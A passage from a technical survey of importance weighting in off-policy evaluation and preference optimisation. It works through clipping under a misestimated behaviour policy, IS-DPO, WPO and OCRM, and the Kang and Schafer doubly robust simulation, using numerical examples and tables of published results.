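### Clipping when μ̂ is wrong

With a cap of M, the estimate tends to

Σ μ(y) × min{π(y)/μ̂(y), M} × r(y).

Clipping doesn't change the error from a response whose estimated weight is below the cap M. A response whose estimated weight is above the cap contributes M × μ(y) × r(y), regardless of the size of the error in μ̂. That contribution is too small if the correct weight π(y)/μ(y) is greater than M, and too large if it is less.

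Subtracting the unclipped limit gives the change due to clipping,

−Σ μ(y) × max{π(y)/μ̂(y) − M, 0} × r(y).

If no reward is negative, clipping can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. It therefore offsets errors in μ̂ that inflate the estimate and worsens errors that lower it. The table shows both cases, with π = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a true value of 0.70. The standard deviations are for 1,000 logged responses.

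| Denominator | Cap | Limit of the estimate | Standard deviation | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True μ (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | None | 0.70 | 0.056 | 1.00 |
| True μ | 3 | 0.40 | 0.028 | 0.70 |
| μ̂ = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | None | 1.29 | 0.113 | 1.58 |
| μ̂ = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | 6 | 0.69 | 0.056 | 0.98 |
| μ̂ = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | 3 | 0.39 | 0.028 | 0.68 |
| μ̂ = (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) | None | 0.41 | 0.028 | 0.75 |
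| μ̂ = (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) | 2 | 0.31 | 0.018 | 0.65 |

When μ̂ understates the probability of C, a cap of 6 removes almost all the error because 6 is C's correct weight. An analyst who doesn't know μ can't know that weight. A cap of 3 overcorrects. When μ̂ overstates the probability of C, the estimate is already too low at 0.41, and any cap low enough to change it makes it worse. Self-normalising would raise it to 0.55.

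These directions depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. If every reward is negative, clipping raises the estimate instead of lowering it. Self-normalising avoids this problem because adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the estimate.

Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, found a similar pattern in simulated medical data (by "trimming" they mean clipping). Each of their 1,000 datasets had 500 people and ten characteristics. The true propensity score had ten interactions and three squared terms, but they fitted a logistic regression with neither. Without clipping, the estimated treatment effect was off by 30.3%. Capping the weights at their 87th percentile reduced this to 6.5%, but lower caps increased the bias again. When the logistic regression was correct, there was little bias without clipping, and clipping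 hardly helped. Boosted trees, a more flexible model, did about as well without clipping as the logistic regression did at its best cap. Lee and colleagues therefore advise analysts to improve the propensity model before relying on clipping.

In training, the cap also limits how far the policy can move, because raising π(y) above M × μ̂(y) does not increase that response's contribution to the estimate. With μ̂ = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and a cap of 3, the limit for C is 0.15. Maximising the clipped estimate gives C a probability of 0.15 and B the other 0.85, for a true value of 0.575. With the true μ and the same cap, C would get 0.30 and the true value would be 0.65. Understating μ(C) inflates C's apparent reward, but it also makes the cap take effect at a lower probability. Several importance-weighted versions of DPO clip their weights, so they depend on μ̂ in the same way.

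When responses are long, every weight can exceed the cap, and clipping then makes them all equal. If π equals μ, every correct weight is 1, but the earlier error of 0.01 per token raises the weights of 500-token responses to about 148. A cap of 10 reduces them all to 10, so the estimate is ten times the plain average of the logged rewards.

### Choosing the cap

A lower cap usually reduces the variance, whether or not it brings the estimate closer to the truth. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) points out that a cap of zero gives the constant estimate 0, which has no variance. In the table, the standard deviation is 0.028 for limits of 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41, which come from three different denominators. The standard deviation is the same whether the cap or μ̂ caused the shortfall. Lee and colleagues found that standard errors kept falling at caps where the bias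 was rising, and they could identify the best cap only because they had set the true effect themselves.

Adding an estimate of the bias doesn't solve the problem. Ionides proposes choosing the cap that minimises the estimated squared bias plus the estimated variance, where the bias is estimated by the average amount by which clipping lowers w × r. This estimate is correct if the weights are correct, but otherwise it measures the distance from an unclipped estimate that is itself wrong. With μ̂ = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and a cap of 6, the estimated bias would be about −0.60, when the actual bias is −0.01. With 1,000 responses, this method would typically give a cap of about 11.9, which leaves the estimate near 1.28.

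The √n rule doesn't help either, because for 1,000 responses it gives a cap of 32, which is above every weight in the example. Any cap that grows without limit eventually restores the unclipped estimate, with all the bias from μ̂. A fixed cap keeps limiting the inflation as the dataset grows, but the bias it introduces doesn't shrink.

### Checks to run before clipping

The average weight is most informative before clipping. In the example, it is 1.58 when μ̂ inflates the estimate and 0.75 when μ̂ shrinks it, so it indicates whether a cap is likely to help. Clipping at 6 lowers the 1.58 to 0.98, which looks normal. It also hides another warning sign by replacing the impossible value of 1.29 with a plausible 0.69.

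For long responses, the share of responses at the cap is a steadier check on the weights than their average. Correct weights average 1, so at most 1/M of the responses from μ can have weights of M or more. If 30% of responses in a large dataset reach a cap of 10, chance is an unlikely explanation, and μ̂ is probably too small for many of them. But weights can pass this check and still be wrong. In the example, 10% of responses exceed a cap of 6, well within the limit of one sixth, even though C's weight is twice what it should be. The check also can't detect weights that are too small.

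A calibration check compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) describes a version for experiments that record their own probabilities, in which the analyst sorts decisions into bins by recorded probability and compares the average in each bin with the share of people who received the treatment. An analyst could do the same for tokens in text. If μ̂ gives a probability of 0.2 to tokens that occur 20.2% of the time, the difference is two standard errors with 160,000 independent predictions, which a large preference dataset could supply. However, a bin mixes many contexts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

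The check needs responses that the analyst didn't use to fit μ̂. Jeunen and London point out that if μ̂ consists of frequencies counted in the same log, it will always match them. They also show that self-normalising leaves the bias from an omitted influence unchanged, because the average weight is already 1.

The most direct check is to compare the weighted estimate with a reliable value for the same policy, as the random news log made possible. A developer can get this value by sampling new responses from π for a few hundred prompts and having the original judge score them. The comparison measures the combined error from μ̂ and the cap, but only for that version of π, which further training will change.

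## Importance-weighted DPO and related corrections

Importance weighting lets a fixed set of preference pairs stand in for fresh samples from the model being trained, but it requires dividing by an estimate of the behaviour policy, which ordinary DPO does not do. IS-DPO uses the reference model as this estimate, although other models wrote the responses in at least two of its three test datasets. WPO leaves the behaviour policy out of its weights. Both methods have beaten DPO in experiments, so something other than correct weights must explain their success.

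### The IS-DPO objective

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen and colleagues start from a known weakness of offline DPO. If training goes on too long, the model keeps moving away from the reference model while its responses get worse. They attribute this to the way DPO limits that movement. Let ρ be log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]. Near the start of training, the DPO loss for a pair is approximately

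log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8.

The middle term favours the preferred response, and the last term regularises the model. When both responses are sampled from the current π, the average gradient of the last term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL penalty. This no longer holds if the responses came from π_ref and π has since changed, and the last term can then lower the probabilities of both logged responses.

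IS-DPO therefore multiplies the loss for each pair by

w = [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] × [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

Nguyen and colleagues assume in their theorem that π_ref generated both responses and that π can produce exactly the same responses as π_ref. The weighted loss then equals, on average, the DPO loss on fresh pairs from π, by the importance-weighting identity applied to pairs. They also claim that weighting makes the gradient of ρ²/2 equal to that of the KL divergence, which is true up to a harmless factor of 2. The weight must be held constant when taking the gradient, because otherwise training could reduce the loss just by making the logged responses improbable.

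If μ rather than π_ref generated the responses, IS-DPO trains as though both responses in each pair came from a distribution proportional to μ(y)π(y)/π_ref(y). At the start of training, π is a copy of π_ref, so every weight is 1 whatever μ was. IS-DPO therefore adjusts only for how the model has changed since training began, not for the original gap between the data and the model.

Nguyen and colleagues clip the weights to limit the variance, but their printed formula, max(w, ε), raises small weights to ε and leaves large ones unchanged. An upper cap would be min(w, ε). Their description and results both fit a cap, so the formula is probably a misprint. A developer who copied it would have no protection against large weights and would also train too heavily on pairs that should have small weights.

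### Who wrote the responses

The experiments use three preference datasets. For TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) lists the sources of the summaries as the current policy, the initial policy, the original reference summaries and various baselines. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the human labels with a reward model's, but this doesn't change where the summaries came from. They don't say whether they kept the original summaries or sampled new ones from their own reference model, and the premise could hold only if they sampled new ones.

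The premise is false for Anthropic's dialogue dataset (Anthropic-HH). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes three groups of models, nearly all with 52 billion parameters. About 86,000 comparisons came from a model trained to imitate its own behaviour under a helpful prompt. Another 54,000 came from rejection sampling, which usually meant generating 16 responses and keeping the one a preference model scored highest. The last 22,000 came from a succession of models trained with reinforcement learning and updated roughly weekly. The two responses in a comparison could come from different models.

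μ would be hard to compute even with all these models. Keeping the best of 16 responses makes a top-scoring response up to 16 times as likely as under the original model and almost eliminates poor ones, so a response's probability depends on how it ranks among the model's other possible responses. The reference model in the IS-DPO experiment was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on the preferred responses and TL;DR summaries.

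The premise is also false for UltraFeedback, whose responses came from a pool of 17 models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses UltraFeedback as its example of data whose sampling probabilities a developer cannot obtain. Barla, Nevali and colleagues point out that the guarantee for χPO, a DPO variant with a stronger penalty, assumes that the reference model generated the data. Nguyen and colleagues compare IS-DPO with χPO, among other methods.

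### What a wrong denominator changes

Putting the distribution of winners in the denominator divides each correct weight by twice the response's win rate. In the three-response example, this lowers the weight of the best response, C, from 6 to 4.5 and raises that of the worst, A, from 0.40 to 0.47, which is why the value estimate was 0.54 instead of 0.70.

The same error matters less in the IS-DPO loss. A pair's weight is a product over its two responses, so it doesn't depend on which one won. An error in the weight therefore changes only how much the pair counts, which doesn't affect DPO's optimum if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the model class contains the optimal policy, and coverage is complete. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) draws the same distinction for prediction models in general, where weighting is unnecessary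 if the model class contains the truth but can matter if it doesn't.

Language models probably don't meet these conditions, so the weights probably matter. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case in which, even with unlimited data, DPO can learn the right ranking or the opposite one, depending on how often each pair appears. The restricted model from the DPO section is a milder case. It has to give B and C the same reward relative to A, although their true rewards are 0.5 and 1. The table shows the reward DPO would fit under different weights, for two fixed target policies.

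| Factor for each response in the pair | Fitted reward if π = μ | Fitted reward if π = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| π/μ (correct) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| π/(distribution of winners) | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| π/μ̂, with μ̂ = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| π alone | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Using the winners' distribution as the denominator lowers the value estimate by 23% but changes the fitted reward by only 0.02. The other wrong denominator, μ̂, inflates the value estimate by 84% and the fitted reward by 7%. The fitted reward lies between 0.5 and 1 whatever the weights, while the value estimate has no such limit. With long responses, the errors multiply across tokens, so a few pairs could still dominate the loss.

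The last row shows that weighting by π alone moves the fit part of the way towards the correct answer once the policy has changed a lot. When π equals μ, no correction is needed, and this weighting makes the fit worse because common responses count for too much.

### Results for IS-DPO

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B in all their experiments. On TL;DR, the same reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, labelled the training pairs and judged the trained policies, so the evaluation was not independent of the training signal. With β = 0.01, DPO and most of its variants reached their best win rates after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, while IS-DPO and χPO avoided the decline. With β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other methods and still scored higher.

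On the other two datasets, they trained for one pass with β = 0.05. The win rates for Anthropic-HH are against the dataset's preferred responses, and the two benchmark scores are for models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | HH: reward model (%) | HH: GPT judge (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| DPO with an added SFT loss | 81.5 | 66.5 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
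| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9 | 58.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

The gains of about 3 points over DPO on Anthropic-HH are larger than the variation between three training runs, which was below 1 point for both methods. But the GPT judge was used on only 256 prompts, and the variation between runs doesn't include the error from sampling those prompts. The UltraFeedback results show little difference between IS-DPO and DPO. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 6% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is larger than the 0.5-point gap. The MT-Bench gap is 0.05, and GPT-4's scores can differ by up to 0.1 when it grades the same outputs twice.

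The premise is false for Anthropic-HH, the real preference dataset on which IS-DPO has its clearest gain, so that gain can't be evidence that the weights make old pairs work like newly sampled ones.

In the clipping experiment on TL;DR, a cap with log ε = 1 gave the highest win rate, about 92%, and moved the policy furthest from the reference model. If the logarithm is natural, no pair counted more than 2.7 times as much as it did at the start. The cap therefore blocked most of the upward correction, and the weights mainly reduced the influence of some pairs.

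IS-DPO weights each pair by exp([m(y_w) + m(y_l)]/β), where m is DPO's implicit reward. A pair therefore loses influence when training lowers the probabilities of both its responses, as DPO often does. The average ratio π/π_ref fell steadily during training, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as implicit early stopping because the model learns from fewer and fewer pairs.

If π_ref had generated the responses and the dataset were large enough, the average ratio would have stayed at 1. It fell, which suggests that π moved to text that the data don't contain. At low β, the square root of the KL divergence settled around 5.5, so the divergence was about 30. A typical response from π is therefore about e³⁰, or ten trillion, times as likely under π as under π_ref. No real dataset drawn from π_ref would contain such responses, so even correct weights could not have reproduced online training at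 that divergence.

The early-stopping explanation is also incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size. If all the importance weights fell together, AdamW would undo much of the resulting reduction in step size, so differences in weight between pairs probably matter more than the average weight.

### WPO leaves the behaviour policy out

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO* (Weighted Preference Optimization), also try to imitate online training, but they use only the current policy, π. They imagine repeatedly sampling two responses from π and keeping the pair whenever the dataset contains a label for it. Each logged pair would then appear in proportion to π(y_w)π(y_l), so they multiply its DPO loss by that product and treat the product as a constant when computing the gradient.

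In the argument, every logged pair counts once, so μ drops out of the formula, but μ determined which pairs were logged. Averaged over the datasets that μ could have produced, a pair's influence is proportional to μ(y)μ(y′)π(y)π(y′), as in the last row of the table on fitted rewards. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that WPO's weights are a correct importance weighting only if the sampler gave every response the same probability, which no usable language model does.

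In practice, WPO replaces π(y) with the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A 300-token response whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5 instead of about 10⁻⁹⁰. A second adjustment, which Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues call sampled alignment, divides each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens at that position. With three possible tokens at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, that sum is 0.42, and the tokens get factors of 1.19, 0.95 and 0.24. Responses sampled from the model therefore get weights near 1, even on prompts where its probability is spread over many tokens.

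WPO was tested on UltraFeedback and on mixed datasets with five responses per prompt from the starting model and one from GPT-4 Turbo. Its scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Source of the pairs | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Mixed | 37.9 | 42.0 |
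| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mixed | 44.2 | 45.8 |

WPO did less well on knowledge and reasoning, where its average score across six benchmarks was slightly below DPO's in all four settings. For Llama trained on mixed data, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 75.1% after DPO and 66.7% after WPO.

### Correct weights against a known sampler

Ackermann and colleagues apply importance weighting to the reward model instead of the policy. A reward model trained on one policy's responses becomes less accurate as reinforcement learning changes the policy. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), pauses policy training at intervals and retrains the reward model on the original pairs, weighting each pair by the ratios of the current policy's probabilities to the original policy's for both responses. Policy training then resumes with the new reward model.

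The premise holds here because the researchers sampled 278,496 pairs from their own SFT model at temperature 1, so they could compute μ exactly. They prove that the retrained reward model converges to the best one available for the current policy, with an error bound proportional to the largest possible weight. They acknowledge as a limitation that the method requires known probabilities, which rules out datasets such as UltraFeedback.

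On TL;DR summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter model and a stronger reward model as judge, OCRM raised the win rate from 62.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 71.4% after one round of retraining and 73.6% after two. But most of this gain had little to do with the weights. To reduce the variance, Ackermann and colleagues took the ratio of the current policy to a mixture of the two policies, which limits the ratio to 10, and then raised it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore 1.002, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.986.

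Each round of OCRM also moves the anchor of the KL penalty to the latest policy. In a separate single-run comparison, moving the anchor without retraining the reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the complete method with one round of retraining reached 68.6%. The ablations don't include retraining the reward model with equal weights, so even this further gain of about 1 point may not come from the weighting. Raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03, which makes the weights much less uniform, produced no clear trend.

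Importance weighting can still help when μ is known. In a small two-dimensional task, the same researchers used the full weights and came close to the best policy in three rounds, while ordinary reinforcement learning stalled. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best strength of correction depends on how extreme the weights are, how accurately the analyst estimates them and how badly the model is misspecified. Weights over long text are extreme enough to favour a very weak correction even when they are exact.

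### Why incorrect weights can still help

Low variance explains part of WPO's success. On Mistral 7B, WPO scored 22.0 with plain length-normalised weights and 24.4 with sampled alignment, which made the weights of the model's own responses more uniform. A third version fell between the two in both score and uniformity. Low variance can explain why WPO's weights might do better than full sequence ratios, but not why they do better than ordinary DPO, which gives every pair the same weight and scored 20.6.

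Another possibility is that the weights reduce the influence of responses the model would hardly ever produce. If so, WPO should help less when the model wrote most of the responses itself. For Llama, the gain over DPO was 5.6 points on UltraFeedback and 1.6 on the mixed data, which fits this explanation, but for Mistral the gain was slightly larger on the mixed data (4.1 points, against 3.8 on UltraFeedback). Ackermann and colleagues tested WPO on pairs that came entirely from the starting model. They report a consistent improvement over DPO, but in their main table WPO is ahead in only three of six comparisons, all on summaries. On chatbot data it was behind with both models, by 1.5 and 3.1 points. Overall, these results favour the explanation, though the datasets and judges also differ.

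The benefit seems to come mostly from the rejected responses. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues found that weighting by the rejected response alone generally worked about as well as WPO, while weighting by the preferred response alone did worse than DPO in most settings. They conclude that it matters more for the rejected responses to resemble the model's own than for the preferred ones to do so. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which a small share of rejected responses from the model itself raised DPO's score.

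One-sided weights also change what DPO learns, because they depend on which response won. If each pair counts in proportion to the winner's weight, DPO fits a reward gap of

r(y) − r(y′) + log[w(y)/w(y′)],

which adds a bonus for responses the model already finds likely. Weighting by the loser subtracts the same amount. With length-normalised weights and responses of L tokens, this is much like lowering β by 1/L in the first case and raising it by 1/L in the second. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues used β = 0.01, so for 300-token responses the effective values would be about 0.007 and 0.013. This could explain why weighting by the winner did badly. It can't explain the gains from full WPO, whose weights are the same whichever response won.

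The weights could also act as a regulariser, limiting overfitting even if they are incorrect. When Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues trained Mistral for five passes over UltraFeedback, DPO's performance declined sharply after the second pass and WPO's didn't. DPO's peak was still below WPO's, so stopping DPO early would not have closed the gap. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, however, WPO deteriorated with longer training just as DPO did. Regularisation could explain IS-DPO's results at low β, where the model stayed closer to the reference than under DPO, but not at β = 0.1, where it moved further away.

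Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested DPO and WPO on speech in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* They trained a speech generator to prefer human recordings over its own output, so the winners and losers had different behaviour policies. Before this training, a speech recogniser got 3.9% of the generator's words wrong. With β = 0.1, the error rate rose to 4.6% after DPO and 4.8% after WPO. With β = 0.01, which weakens the KL penalty, it rose to 29.8% after DPO and 25.6% after WPO. WPO did less harm than DPO when the penalty was weak, as a regulariser would, but both methods made the generator worse.

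## The Kang and Schafer simulation: doubly robust estimates when both models are wrong

A doubly robust estimator applies importance weights only to the part of the reward that an outcome model q̂ failed to predict, which reduces the effect of errors in the weights. The estimate converges to the truth if either the estimated behaviour policy μ̂ or q̂ is correct. With language models, both are usually wrong. In a well-known simulation by Joseph Kang and Joseph Schafer, combining two slightly wrong models gave a far worse estimate than using one of them alone.

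### Predict, then correct

Take a single prompt. The first step averages the predicted rewards under the target policy, Σ π(y) q̂(y). With text, a developer can approximate this sum by sampling responses from π and scoring them with a reward model. If q̂ is too low on the responses that π favours, the average is too low as well. The logged responses reveal such errors because their true rewards are known. The second step therefore adds the weighted average of the prediction errors:

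estimate = Σ π(y) q̂(y) + average over the log of [π(y)/μ̂(y)] × [r(y) − q̂(y)].

Suppose that μ̂ and q̂ are fixed, for instance because the analyst fitted them to other data. The second term then tends to Σ π(y) × [μ(y)/μ̂(y)] × [r(y) − q̂(y)]. Subtracting the true value Σ π(y) r(y) from the whole leaves

bias = Σ π(y) × (μ(y)/μ̂(y) − 1) × (r(y) − q̂(y)).

Dudík and colleagues derive this formula for policies that choose among a limited set of actions. Each term multiplies an error in μ̂ by an error in q̂, so the bias is zero if at least one of the two models is correct for each response. Setting q̂ to zero gives the bias of weighting alone. Leaving out the correction gives the bias of the outcome model alone, Σ π(y) × (q̂(y) − r(y)).

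The same steps work for any weight w(y), including a clipped one:

bias = Σ [μ(y)w(y) − π(y)] × [r(y) − q̂(y)].

In the three-response example, μ̂ gives C a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.1, and π gives it 0.6. Suppose q̂ predicts rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.8, so its only error is on C, whose true reward is 1.

| Estimator | Limit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 0.58 | −0.12 |
| Weighting alone | 1.29 | +0.59 |
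| Both combined | 0.82 | +0.12 |
| Both combined, weights capped at 3 | 0.64 | −0.06 |

Combining the models is much better than weighting alone, but no better than the outcome model alone. C's correct weight is 6, which would add 0.12 and give exactly 0.70. The estimate uses a weight of 12, so the correction is twice as large as it should be.

This is the break-even point, because the correction improves the estimate when μ̂(C) is more than half of C's true probability and worsens it when μ̂(C) is less than half. With μ̂(C) = 0.02, the combined estimate would be 1.18. As with plain weighting, overstating a probability is safer than understating it, because overstating only makes the correction too small.

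Long responses easily pass the break-even point. If the factor-of-20 error from the earlier 300-token example affected every response that π favours, and q̂ were too low by 0.01 on average, the combined estimate would be about 0.19 too high.

Capping the weights limits this, as the last row of the table shows. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, derive two ways of reducing the weights, each by minimising a bound on the mean squared error. A bound that assumes nothing about the quality of q̂ gives ordinary clipping. A bound that accounts for how well q̂ fits gives a rule that replaces w with λw/(w² + λ), where λ is a constant. With λ = 36, a weight of 6 becomes 3 and a weight of 60 becomes 0.6, so the most extreme weights have little effect on the estimate. Both derivations assume that the original weights are correct, but the second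 rule may still suit a wrong μ̂, since a very large weight often means that μ̂ is too small.

### Two models that look right

In *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2007), Kang and Schafer tested Bang and Robins's 2005 claim that a doubly robust estimate has little bias if either model is nearly correct. In their simulation of missing data, a researcher wants the average outcome in a population but has recorded it for only some people. The propensity score here is the probability that a person's outcome is recorded.

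Each simulated person has four independent characteristics, z₁ to z₄, drawn from a standard normal distribution. They determine both the outcome and the chance of its being recorded:

outcome = 210 + 27.4z₁ + 13.7(z₂ + z₃ + z₄) + noise,

P(recorded) = σ(−z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 0.25z₃ − 0.1z₄).

The population average is 210. About half the outcomes are recorded, and those average 200, so ignoring the problem gives an error of −10.

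The analyst sees four distorted versions of the characteristics, such as exp(z₁/2) and (z₂ + z₄ + 20)², and uses them in a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the probability. Both models are therefore wrong, though neither appears to be. In a typical sample of 200 people, the linear regression explains 81% of the variance in the recorded outcomes, and standard plots show no obvious problem. Each wrong model's fitted values have a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the corresponding correct model.

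The table gives results over 1,000 simulated samples with both models wrong. RMSE is the root mean squared error.

| Method | Bias, 200 people | RMSE, 200 people | Bias, 1,000 people | RMSE, 1,000 people | Median error, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting, divided by the sum of the weights | 1.58 | 8.35 | 5.05 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Outcome regression | −0.57 | 3.26 | −0.84 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
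| Standard doubly robust | −5.12 | 12.96 | −21.03 | 157.21 | 5.32 |
| Regression with five propensity groups as extra predictors | −1.27 | 3.51 | −1.49 | 2.10 | 1.56 |

When one model was correct, the standard doubly robust estimator worked as expected. With 1,000 people, its RMSE was 1.75 if only the regression was wrong and 1.49 if only the propensity model was wrong. When both were wrong, its average error was twice that of making no adjustment. The last row shows the best doubly robust method that Kang and Schafer tried with both models wrong, which still did worse than the regression alone. In every case, using the estimated propensities tended to move the regression estimate in the wrong direction.

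### The reply by Robins and co-authors

In *Comment*, one of several replies published with the paper, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) repeated the simulation and traced the worst results to a handful of people. In one sample of 1,000, a person whose correct weight was 38.7 had an estimated weight of 17,068. Two samples gave doubly robust estimates of −2,213 and −175 when the true average was 210. Without those two samples, the variance of the estimates falls from 6,854 to 890, though the rest are still about 11 too low on average. The RMSE therefore varies widely between runs of the simulation. Kang and Schafer got 157, Robins and colleagues got 84, and Tan (2007), in another *Comment*, got 308. The median error barely changed, at 5.32 for Kang and Schafer and 5.56 for Tan.

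Robins, Sued and colleagues also argued that the example happened to favour regression, because a line fitted to the recorded outcomes gave good predictions for the missing ones. To test this, they hid the recorded outcomes and revealed the missing ones. The table gives the RMSE, computed from their published mean squared errors, for samples of 1,000 people when both models are wrong.

| Method | Original | Roles reversed |
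|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 1.70 | 5.16 |
| Plain weighting | 204 | 2.54 |
| Weighting, divided by the sum of the weights | 11.5 | 3.97 |
| Standard doubly robust | 83.9 | 3.40 |
| Bounded: regression fitted with inverse-propensity weights | 3.33 | 3.14 |
| Bounded: regression with the propensity as an extra predictor | 2.83 | 2.99 |
| Bounded: propensities adjusted to fit the outcome model | 3.81 | 3.34 |

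Every doubly robust estimator now beat the regression, but plain weighting, which uses only one of the wrong models, beat them all. With 200 people and the roles reversed, the doubly robust estimators beat every method that uses only one model.

Robins, Sued and colleagues proposed the bounded estimators as a repair. If every outcome lies between 0 and 1, an estimate of their average should too, but a correction with a weight of 17,068 can take it far outside that range. One kind of bounded estimator fits the regression so that its weighted prediction errors average zero, which makes a separate correction unnecessary. Another adjusts the propensities so that a weighted average of the recorded outcomes is enough, which keeps the estimate between the smallest and largest of those outcomes. Neither kind was the most accurate in either column, but neither failed badly. An analyst who cannot tell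 which column describes the data therefore has good reason to choose a bounded estimator.

In their *Rejoinder* (2007), Kang and Schafer denied that they had chosen the example to favour regression. They had fixed its features in advance to resemble a study of dieting and body mass among adolescent girls, and had expected the doubly robust methods to do better. They explained that regression did well because its fitted line was too low in the middle of the range and too high at both ends, and these errors nearly cancelled. When the observed and missing groups were swapped, the line was too high almost everywhere for the people whose outcomes were missing.

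A plot of the regression errors against the estimated propensities shows the reversed problem. Kang and Schafer corrected it by letting the outcome prediction vary flexibly with the estimated propensity, which lowered the RMSE from 5.16 to 2.77, slightly below that of the best bounded estimator. This method uses μ̂ to find and correct errors in q̂ without dividing by μ̂. A developer could similarly check whether a reward model's errors on logged responses depend on the responses' estimated log-probabilities.

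Tan concluded that two wrong models are not necessarily better or worse than one. Changing a single characteristic of the simulation reversed the ranking. After that change, with 1,000 people, the RMSE was 2.67 for regression, 1.46 for Tan's own doubly robust estimator, and 441 for the standard doubly robust estimator.

Tan also points out that propensity models have the advantage of learning from everyone. An outcome model learns only from people whose outcomes were recorded, so ordinary checks cannot reveal its errors where outcomes are missing. Much of this advantage is lost with text, because a response that μ rarely produces is rare in the data used to fit both μ̂ and q̂. Both models are therefore likely to be least accurate on the same responses, and if π favours those responses, the product in the bias formula is large.

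Since analysts seldom know which model is right, Robins, Sued and colleagues suggest fitting several propensity models and several outcome models, then computing the doubly robust estimate for every pair. If one propensity model is correct, all the estimates that use it should agree in large samples, whatever the outcome model, and the same holds for a correct outcome model. In language model alignment, a developer could combine three versions of the estimated behaviour policy μ̂ with three reward models and look at the spread of the nine estimates. Agreement would not prove that any of the models is right, because they could all share an error.

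### Calibrated weights

Later researchers often choose weights that balance the data directly instead of inverting a fitted probability. Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, study a method that makes the weights as even as possible while matching the weighted averages of chosen characteristics to those of the target group. The estimate is doubly robust even without an outcome model. It is consistent if either the outcome or the logarithm of the correct weight is a linear function of the matched characteristics. Adding a linear outcome model doesn't change the estimate, since the weights already balance every linear prediction. The estimate of the missing average is also bounded.

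In the three-response example, the analyst could weight the log so that its average predicted reward q̂ matches the average under π, which is 0.58. The most even weights that do this produce a mixture of 9% A, 50% B and 41% C, with an average reward of 0.66. This estimate is closer to 0.70 than the outcome model alone (0.58) or the standard combination (0.82), and it doesn't use μ̂. With real text, a developer could weight the log to match samples from π on length, format and reward-model score.

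Calibration did much better than the standard doubly robust estimator on Kang and Schafer's simulation when both models were wrong, according to *Oracle, Multiple Robust and Multipurpose Calibration in a Missing Response Problem* (2014). But calibration cannot remove the bias from characteristics that the analyst has measured or transformed wrongly. In simulations of treatments that change over time, *Joint calibrated estimation of inverse probability of treatment and censoring weights* (2018) found that calibrated weights had much lower variance than fitted ones under misspecification, but that both had biases that did not shrink with more data. *Robust Estimation of Propensity Score Weights via Subclassification* (2016) found that calibrated weights did better than trimmed ones except when both models were wrong.

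### Cross-fitting and the product of the errors

Flexible models such as neural networks can reduce misspecification, but they learn slowly and can memorise their data. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) shows how to use such models and still get valid confidence intervals.

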